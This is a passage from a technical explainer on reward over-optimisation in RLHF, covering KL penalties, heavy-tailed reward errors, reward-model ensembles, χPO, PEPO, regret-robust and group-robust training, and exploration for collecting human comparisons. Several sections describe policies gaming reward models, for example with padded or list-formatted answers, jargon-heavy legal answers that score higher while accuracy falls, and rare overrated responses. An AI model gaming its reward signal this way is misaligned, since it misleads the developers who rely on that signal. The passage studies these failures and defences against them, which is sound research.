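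Fresh judgements can delay the decline. If the developer divides training into k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × ln k, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues saw the same general pattern in experiments, where retraining slowed over-optimisation but each further round helped less.

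### What the KL penalty can do

In the three-response example, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 stops the policy close to its best point. But the developer sees only the learned reward, which keeps rising as β falls, so they need new human judgements to find where acceptability peaks.

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. At the same distance, penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), unrestrained training usually improved only modestly on the starting model. A KL penalty did better, and penalising large gradients instead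 did better still, most clearly when the reward model was weak.

The penalty does not depend on how much evidence supports a score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. Suppose the estimates are 1.1 and 1.0, the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, and β is 0.1. RLHF then produces the uncertain response 73% of the time, however many comparisons support the other one. A larger β weakens this preference, but it equally weakens preferences based on thousands of judgements.

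A small divergence also doesn't guarantee a small loss of quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model during training on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The reported KL divergence was still only 0.007. If that figure is an average per token, as training software often reports, the divergence for a 300-token answer would be about 2. By the end of training, answers were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, but accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

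### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme scores are common enough. This can happen when the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The policy can then raise its average score a great deal by very occasionally giving an enormously overrated response. Nearly all its responses stay the same, so the KL divergence is tiny.

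Suppose the reference policy has probability 1/x² of producing a response whose estimated reward exceeds its true reward by more than x. Each policy in the table produces such responses more often, which adds at least 10 to its average score.

| Overrated by more than | Chance under reference policy | Chance under new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
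| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

In the last row, 999 responses in 1,000 are as good as before, and the other one may be worthless. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to the average would require a divergence of at least 50.

The robustness guarantee that Brekelmans and colleagues derived for the KL penalty also fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed. To allow for overrated responses, the guarantee subtracts β × ln(the average of exp(error/β) under the reference policy). For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the deduction is 1/(2β), which is 1 when β is 0.5. For heavy-tailed errors, the average is infinite, so no value of β gives any guarantee. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing KL with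 a related measure, the Rényi divergence, prevents unlimited score inflation for one family of heavy-tailed rewards.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, and scores for random text mostly had light tails too. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have had a divergence of 13 and an average score only 0.026 higher, so these reward models offered no way to raise the score much while keeping the divergence small. Even if a policy could do so, training might not find it. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to find one when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme at the expense of ordinary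 quality.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting rewards to a fixed range, but this doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true reward grow without limit if true reward has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent. In the three-response example, every reward lies between 0 and 1, yet weakening the penalty reduced the share of acceptable responses from 82% to 47%.

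## How do robust methods stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors?

Robust methods are designed to account for how much evidence supports a response's score, which the KL penalty does not do. Some lower a response's score when several reward models give it conflicting scores. Others replace the KL penalty with one that rises much faster for responses that raters have rarely seen.

### Scoring a response with several reward models

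Suppose ten reward models score two responses. Eight give the first response +1 and two give it −1, while all ten give the second response 0.5. The first response has the higher mean, 0.6 against 0.5, so training on the mean favours it. But its minimum is −1, so training on the minimum favours the second response.

The mean takes no account of the disagreement, while the minimum lets one faulty model veto a good response. Hahami and colleagues derive a score between these extremes by imagining an adversary who decides how much weight each model gets. The weights p start out equal. The adversary can shift weight towards the harshest models, but pays β × KL(q ‖ p) for replacing p with new weights q. The robust score is

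the minimum, over all weights q, of (the sum of qᵢ × rᵢ) + β × KL(q ‖ p),

where rᵢ is model i's score. To find the minimum, write Z for the average of exp(−r/β) over the models, and let q\* be the weights pᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/β)/Z. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = −β ln Z − β ln(q\*ᵢ/pᵢ). If we substitute this for rᵢ, the adversary's total becomes

−β ln Z + β × KL(q ‖ q\*).

The divergence is never negative and is zero when q = q\*, so the adversary chooses q\*. The robust score is therefore −β ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(−r/β).

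With β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two harsh models from 20% to 65%. The weighted average falls to −0.30 and the KL penalty is 0.47, which gives a robust score of 0.18. The second response scores 0.5 for every β because all the models give it that score, so reweighting them has no effect.

| β | Weight on the two harsh models | Robust score | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
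| 5 | 27% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | −0.68 | −1.18 |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | −0.97 | −17.2 |

The score approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so the score is close to the mean. For any positive β, Z is at most exp(−min/β) and at least a tenth of that, because one of the ten models gives the minimum. The score therefore lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β ln 10, a range that shrinks to zero as β does.

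The last column of the table shows a common shortcut, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution and accurate here when β is large. At β = 0.2 it gives −1.18, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores, so no weighted average of them could produce it. This uses the usual sample variance, which divides by nine; dividing by ten gives −1.0, equal to the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a variance estimated from five models already has a typical error of 71%, and the further terms in the exact formula are harder to estimate.

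The derivation uses the same β for the adversary and for the penalty on the policy, but only for simplicity. With separate values, a developer could limit the policy's movement strictly while trusting the ensemble, or allow more movement while trusting the ensemble less. The derivation doesn't determine how cautious to be, and its score is useful only if the models disagree more where their errors are larger.

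### What ensembles achieved in experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of reward model ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human raters, but reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between them. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which set the models' starting weights and the order of the data.

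Picking the best of up to 12,500 responses by the minimum score across several reward models, or by a variance-penalised mean of their scores, did not lead to over-optimisation. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. The plain mean also made the final gold score much higher, but when labels were noisy, the gold score declined late in the process.

Over-optimisation was harder to control when training with PPO. Pessimistic scores reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a heavier penalty (β = 0.2), which prevented much of the policy's improvement. The ensemble let the policy move further from its starting point safely.

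This test may have favoured ensembles because the researchers reversed labels at random. Random reversals contain no consistent preference, such as one for long answers, that all five models could learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons made by people, which can contain such preferences.

Eisenstein and colleagues first had to put the reward models on a common scale. Training on comparisons doesn't fix the overall level of a model's rewards, so the lowest of several scores may come from a model whose scores are all low. They therefore added a small penalty during reward-model training that pulled the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

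In one study, researchers trained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Accuracy on new comparisons from the same source varied by less than one percentage point, but two reward models built on different language models disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. These differences grew as a policy was trained against one of the reward models.

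Reward model ensembles worked best when their members were built from different language models. On a summarisation task, the summaries selected using these ensembles beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. All three figures may be too high, because the comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data. Using the mean of the members' scores or a more cautious combination made little difference, though the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

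### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that no ensemble prevented. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data used a list format, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured only factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which are hard to get wrong. Every model in the ensemble scored answers with these changes higher, so there was no disagreement to penalise. If all ten models in the earlier example gave +1 to a padded answer, its robust score would be +1 for every β.

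The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close comparisons within the kind of data they were trained on. Far from that data, they may all extrapolate in the same direction, and training moves the policy into those regions.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how such shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J models have errors of equal variance, with an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The error in their mean score has the same variance as the mean of

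J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent models. If ρ is zero, this equals J. For any positive ρ it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models the developer adds.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this correlation for ten openly available language models acting as judges. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between their errors was 0.206. The ten judges were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would match five. When two judges differed only in their training seed, their errors were more correlated, at 0.36 to 0.39. At that correlation, an ensemble of five would be equivalent to only two independent models.

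Using different model families reduces the problem without removing it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference, and the effective number of independent judges levelled off between 2.3 and 3.1, depending on the dataset. These studies measured judges choosing between existing responses. A policy that searches for high scores would make the problem worse, because it would look for responses on which the judges make the same mistake.

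Afrin and Shihab prove that reward models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model scores a response at 1, its true quality may be 1, or it may be 0 with every model overrating it by 1. To tell which is true, the developer needs outside evidence, such as a careful human check or a program that tests the answer.

In their experiment, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school-level mathematics problems. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using the minimum score, penalising disagreement and weighting the scores based on correlations each gave 10.8%, a difference far too small to matter with so few problems. Using all five judges gained 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge. The small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.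 Still, the result agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that having several models matters more than how cautiously a developer combines them.

### A penalty that rises faster than KL

Another remedy keeps the reward model unchanged and changes how far the policy may follow it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far a policy can safely move from the reference policy.

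Suppose the reward model's error on response y is e(y), and its root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses is ε. The average error on a new policy's responses is the sum of π(y) × e(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

ε × √C, where C = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y)²/π₀(y).

C is a measure of coverage and equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. If the policy always gives a response that had probability 0.5 under the reference policy, C is 2, so the average error is at most 1.4ε. If that response had probability 0.001, C is 1,000 and the bound is 32ε. From the first case to the second, C rises 500-fold, while the KL divergence rises only tenfold, from 0.69 to 6.9. A penalty on C therefore tracks the possible error much more closely than a KL penalty does.

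Huang and colleagues build this penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats β × ln z as the reward of response y, where z = π(y)/π₀(y). Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO, replacing ln z with z + ln z. The added z comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty that keeps every probability above zero. They also cap the reward gap between two responses so that a single comparison can't produce an extreme value.

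Suppose training makes one response ten times as likely and leaves another's probability unchanged. This corresponds to a reward gap of 2.3β in DPO and 11.3β in χPO, so the same evidence changes the policy much less in χPO. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets a response become up to 22,000 times as likely, while the chi-squared penalty limits the increase to a factor of roughly 11.

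Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses, two of which the reference policy rarely gives. The table shows their example worked out for 100 comparisons and β = 0.1.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| B | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| D | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |

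The learned reward ranks B and C in the wrong order. There is a 13% chance that neither response appears in any of the 100 comparisons, in which case the data can't show which of them is good. DPO still gives C most of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.26 under the reference policy to 0.20. χPO raises it to 0.47, mostly by giving A, the best of the responses people judged.

A larger β helps DPO, but its average reaches only 0.42 at the best setting, where it still gives C too often and gives D more often. DPO with β = 0.1 also makes A and D, the only responses in the data, less likely than before. Practitioners have seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, and this example shows one way that can happen.

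Huang and colleagues prove that χPO falls short of any given policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's own coverage and n is the number of comparisons. The method can therefore match a good policy once the data cover what that policy does. DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover everything that any policy under consideration might do. The best β for χPO depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. β can be set without knowing C, but the bound then weakens to C/√n. The bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

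### When the source of the data is unknown

χPO's guarantee requires the reference policy to have written the responses that people compared. Developers often use public datasets instead. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many language models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. π₀ then no longer shows which responses the data cover.

Barla and colleagues avoid the problem with an ensemble of policies. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a slightly more cautious version of DPO on each. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. (The full method first corrects for differences in scale.) Suppose three policies assign these probabilities to three responses:

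| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Third policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| PEPO | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

PEPO favours Y because the three policies agree on it, whereas averaging would favour X. Each policy learned from a different subset of the comparisons, so a preference that appears in only one subset has little effect.

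The developer can't list every possible response to calculate these probabilities, but can still sample from them. One policy proposes a response, and the sampler accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. When the first policy makes the proposals, the sampler accepts X one time in six and Y every time. The more the policies disagree, the more proposals this takes. For their larger tests, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time.

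DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through UltraFeedback and then fell sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when it used two or three policies. Using more policies made results worse for two of the models, because each policy had less data. PEPO's best win rate was 76.1% for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. χPO was at a disadvantage because UltraFeedback breaks its assumption about the source of the data.

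The theory behind PEPO covers only a finite list of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it is too large to be useful for ordinary text. χPO's theory applies to language models but requires knowledge of where the data came from. Barla and colleagues leave open whether one method can have both advantages. PEPO also doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

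### When caution costs too much

A policy that avoids every uncertain response also misses real improvements. Wang and colleagues compared nine training methods and found that these missed improvements were large. They measured each method by its peak improvement during training, as scored by a separate gold reward model.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Robust training on worst-case value | 0.79 |
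| Ensemble, mean score | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Robust training on worst-case regret | 1.43 |

Training a policy to maximise its worst-case value did worse than ordinary PPO and GRPO, which have no protection against reward errors. Wang and colleagues instead protect against regret, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same rewards.

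For a single prompt, suppose the true rewards may differ from the learned rewards r by a total of at most δ over all responses. An adversary who wants to lower the policy's value subtracts the whole of δ from its most likely response. The worst-case value is therefore

(the sum of πᵢ × rᵢ) − δ × (the largest πᵢ).

An adversary who wants to cause regret can instead add δ to the reward of one response i. This raises the reward of a policy that always gives i by δ, but raises the actual policy's average by only δ × πᵢ. The worst-case regret is

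δ + (the largest value of rᵢ − δ × πᵢ) − (the sum of πᵢ × rᵢ).

Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, and δ is 1.

| Probabilities | Average learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The 50/50 policy has the best worst-case value, and the 90/10 policy has the lowest worst-case regret. Choosing the 50/50 policy over the 90/10 policy raises the worst-case value by only 0.08, but lowers the average by 0.32 if the learned rewards are right. The penalty on value depends only on how concentrated the policy is, so it pushes probability towards the second response even though that response scores far lower. Regret training shifts probability mainly towards responses with scores close to the top, because only they could plausibly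 turn out to be best.

Wang and colleagues prove that when the learned rewards rank all responses correctly, regret training gives a true reward at least as high as value training. Value training can do better when the ranking is wrong, which is when over-optimisation is most harmful. For example, if two responses have learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, but the first is overrated by 0.5 and the second underrated by 0.5, their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.7. The 50/50 policy from value training then earns 0.60, and the 90/10 policy from regret training earns 0.52.

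A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to solve this problem exactly, so the practical method modifies GRPO. It adds a bonus to responses in each sampled group, designed to favour those that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The allowed error δ grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Both refinements matter. A version that gave the whole bonus to one response in each group reached only 1.17, slightly below PPO.

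With δ = 0, worst-case value training would be the same as ordinary training, so a score below GRPO's suggests that δ was too large for this method. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the method is always too cautious. Wang and colleagues gave both robust methods the same information about δ, which is even-handed but may not suit both equally well. The ensemble results also conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, who found that pessimistic ensembles always matched or beat a single reward model in PPO training. The studies used different models, data and settings, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

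The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters. The gold judge was a learned reward model that agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of pairs, so the two may share errors that people would notice. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model's scores to choose the settings and the starting value of δ. A developer without such a judge couldn't tune the method this way or know when to stop at the peak. Each method's average comes from five runs, so the large gap between the two robust methods is better supported than the smaller gap between regret training and GRPO.

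### Protecting the worst-served group

A single reward model also blurs real disagreement, as in the earlier case where 60% of users preferred concise replies and 40% preferred detailed ones. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts DPO to this problem. It calculates the loss separately for each group of raters and trains the policy to reduce the largest of these losses. (The method shares the abbreviation GRPO with group relative policy optimisation but is unrelated to it.)

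Whether this helps depends on what information the policy has about the user. Suppose each user gives a reward of 1 to the style they prefer and −1 to the other. Without information about the user's group, a policy that always writes concisely earns an average reward of 0.2, but the minority gives it −1. Using each style half the time is best for the worst-served group, and earns an average of 0 from both groups. This method also allows the prompt to describe the user's group, in which case the policy can earn a reward of 1 from everyone. Worst-group training then mainly protects groups whose preferences are harder to learn, for instance because few of their members rated replies.

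A group's loss can be large because its labels are noisy, even if the policy serves the group well. If the labels are random, no policy can reduce the group's average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. A group whose members choose the same response 90% of the time can reach about 0.33. Training on whichever group has the largest loss would keep focusing on the first group, although its labels contain nothing to learn. The paper also considers a compromise between the largest loss and the ordinary average, which would limit this effect.

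Worst-group training needs to know which group each rater belongs to. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) uses a method that needs no group labels and is meant to cope with unfamiliar wording and harder problems. It divides each response into segments and lets an adversary put more weight on those with the highest training loss, within a KL or chi-squared limit. Compared with the same training without reweighting, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems and by up to 2.7 points on a programming test, though simple imitation of worked examples matched the robust method on the programming test. The adversary changes only the segments' weights, so if the reward model overrates a segment, the error remains in the training signal.

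## How does exploration decide which human judgements to collect?

Robust methods limit the damage from errors in a reward model, but they don't correct those errors. That requires new human judgements, which take time and money to collect, so the developer has to decide which responses people should compare.

### Gaps in a fixed set of comparisons

In offline learning, the developer collects all the comparisons before training the policy. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses contains a clarifying question. A set of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, and about 20 of them contain such a question. If training then raises the share to 30%, the comparisons that include those 20 responses are the only direct evidence of how people judge responses of this kind.

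In online learning, people judge the current policy's responses during training. The next 10,000 comparisons would then include about 6,000 responses with clarifying questions. If the reward model had overrated these responses, raters would see many of them and prefer the alternatives, and their score would fall. Underrated responses don't get the same correction, because the policy stops giving them and raters rarely see them. A greedy bandit learner gets stuck on reply style B for the same reason.

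A good response can also be too rare at first for the learner to find. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the reference policy gives the better one only once in 22,000 attempts. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the better response's odds by exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million, so it gives that response practically every time. But a learner that compares pairs of its own responses will compare the worse response with itself until it samples the better one, and it has only a 9% chance of doing so in its first 1,000 comparisons.

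*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because only the policy's own randomness produces anything new. The paper proves that online DPO, which repeatedly applies direct preference optimisation to fresh comparisons, can need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with 1/β. In its worst case, the policy has a fixed chance of staying well short of the best one for 134,000 comparisons when β is 0.01, and for 36 billion when β is 0.005.

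### Duelling bandits

When people supply only comparisons, the bandit problem becomes a duelling bandit problem, in which the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) credits Yue and Joachims with introducing this problem in 2009. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) treats each result as random, with probabilities that depend on the pair, and measures the learner's regret against the best option in hindsight.

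In one version, the learner earns the average reward of the two options but does not observe it. Suppose the reply styles A, B and C have true shares of likes of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Pairing C with itself has no regret but gives the learner no information. Pairing C with B has a regret of 0.05, and pairing it with A has a regret of 0.10. The learner can therefore learn only by showing another option alongside C, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it can keep learning about the best option while using that option alone.

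If every option has a reward, the best option is the one with the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a separate line of work that allows more general preferences and therefore needs other definitions of "best". A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options, and a Borda winner has the highest average win rate. Suppose X beats Y 51% of the time and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. X is then the Copeland winner, but Y is the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 69.5% against X's 51%.

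*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys methods for the basic dueling-bandit problem. Language models need the contextual version, in which a reward model must learn how the best option depends on the prompt.

### Which comparison is worth paying for?

In a paid labelling campaign, a developer can choose pairs of responses solely for how informative the labels will be. Suppose five reward models each predict the chance that a labeller will prefer the first response in a pair.

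| Pair | Five predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Toss-up | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Only a rating of the disputed pair can help us tell which models are right. If the rater prefers the first response, we can reweight the models by the probability each gave to that answer. Their weights change from 20% each to 4%, 36%, 8%, 32% and 20%, and the average prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.70. If the rater prefers the second response, the average falls to 0.30. In general, if the predictions have average m and variance v, the average rises by v/m when the rater prefers the first response and falls by v/(1 − m) when the rater prefers the second. The models agree on the clear win and on the toss-up, so v is zero for both pairs and neither answer changes the weights.

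A single reward model would give both the toss-up and the disputed pair a probability of 0.5, so a developer who asks about the least certain predictions may pay for many answers that are close to random. An ensemble distinguishes the two, but choosing pairs by disagreement never selects one on which all the members make the same mistake.

The most informative comparison is also not always the most useful. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared two rules that use an ensemble of reward models. The "infomax" rule picks the pair with the highest variance, as in the table. Double Thompson sampling draws one reward model at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws models until one scores a different response highest. Suppose three of five models score P highest and two score Q highest, but the models' predictions differ most on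 whether R beats S. Infomax would pick R and S, though no model scores either highest, while double Thompson sampling would pick P and Q.

In the experiment, a small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt. The exploration rule picked two, and a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater who compared them. At the end, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 responses, and the simulated rater compared it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which was the best of the four rules tested. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Because the language model was never updated, this gain came from the choice of comparisons.

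*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that choosing questions only for informativeness can produce ones that people find hard to answer. Questions sent out in a batch may also be redundant, because ten similar pairs can all look informative before anyone has judged the first. The time taken to choose a question also matters if raters are waiting. Another weakness of many earlier methods is that they plan for the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this with a guarantee on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is.

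### Tenfold savings in a simulation

The largest reported savings come from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. This Google DeepMind team trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, covering subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The raters were again simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both responses, and the simulated rater chose between them at random, with probabilities calculated from the scores using the Bradley–Terry model.

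They compared four ways of collecting and using the choices:

1. **Offline.** The original policy writes all the responses. The developer fits a reward model to the choices and then trains the policy.
2. **Periodic.** After every 25,600 choices, the developer trains a new reward model and policy on all the data so far, and the new policy writes the next responses.
3. **Online.** The reward model and the policy both change after every 64 choices. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two picked at random.
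4. **Information-directed.** Training is online, but the rater compares the two responses out of 16 on which an ensemble's predictions vary most.

The ensemble has 100 members but adds less than 5% to the number of parameters, because the members are small networks that share the main body of the reward model. Each member sums the outputs of a trained network and a fixed random network. Training makes the members' predictions more similar where there are choices to fit, while the random networks keep them different elsewhere.

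The selected pairs make intuitive sense. One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food expressed a positive or negative sentiment. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which say the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a rater's choice would show which answer people consider correct. The ensemble had not yet seen any choices when the researchers took these examples, so its variance mostly reflected how different two responses were.

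The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both updating online and choosing which questions to ask. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each method and conclude that both changes help greatly, but they don't report how much each one reduces the number of choices needed.

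The comparison between the online and information-directed methods is the better test of question choice, because both update the policy in the same way and choose from 16 responses. The information-directed method also has a larger final network for scoring responses, but the researchers found that a larger network didn't help the other methods.

Moving from offline to online training changes the source of the responses, but the online methods also train the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses and add a small correction that the team calls an "affirmative nudge". Without the nudge, a response with a 70% predicted chance of winning gets a training signal of 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20, and its rival gets −0.20. A nudge of 0.05, for example, changes these to +0.25 and −0.15. Online training without the nudge improved for a while and then collapsed. Reducing the learning rate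 prevented the collapse but lowered performance.

The paper also predicts that a million choices would match a billion offline. This is an extrapolation, since no run used more than about 200,000 choices. The paper fits its curves on the assumption that each tenfold increase in choices reduces the gap to a 100% win rate by the same factor. In the earlier experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, the curves levelled off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

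The measured tenfold saving depends on the simulation. The same simulated rater supplied the training choices and judged the final policy, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which real raters' choices do not. The experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn one complicated set of preferences, but not how much human labour the method would save.

### Optimism about responses nobody has seen

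Choosing well among 16 responses doesn't help if the best response is almost never among them. In the two-response example, a set of 16 responses includes the better one only 0.07% of the time. Optimism bonuses address this by making the policy give unfamiliar responses more often.

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, adds one term to the DPO loss:

α × the sum of ln π(y) over responses y that the reference policy wrote,

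where α sets the strength of the bonus. Since training minimises the loss, this term lowers the probability of typical reference responses and leaves more for others.

This counts as optimism because of what the policy's probabilities imply about rewards. If V is the best achievable reward after the KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

V − r(y) = −β × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

for every response y. Take a response that the reference policy gives almost every time, with β = 0.5. If the new policy gives it half the time, the implied gap between V and its reward is 0.35. If the new policy gives it 10% of the time, the gap is 1.15. Making familiar responses less likely therefore amounts to assuming that the best policy beats them by more. If that assumption is wrong, new comparisons favour the familiar responses, and the ordinary DPO loss makes them more likely again. UCB corrects its optimism in a similar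 way.

XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, the smallest number C for which some fixed distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy under consideration gives it. In the two-response example, a 50/50 distribution achieves C = 2, even though the reference policy gives the better response only once in 22,000 attempts. To get within ε of the best penalised reward, XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. XPO doesn't require the distribution that achieves C as an input. But the theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is harder when β is small. C can also be very large for ordinary text.

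After three rounds of XPO training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 27.3 after the same training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, it scored 27.2 with the bonus and 24.9 without it. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these scores by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

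A bonus can also fail to cause any exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, study a common theoretical version that favours reward models with a high V. Training can raise V by adding the same constant to every reward, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Li and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, the bonus therefore has no effect on the policy. XPO avoids this problem because its term depends on the gap V − r(y), where the constant cancels.

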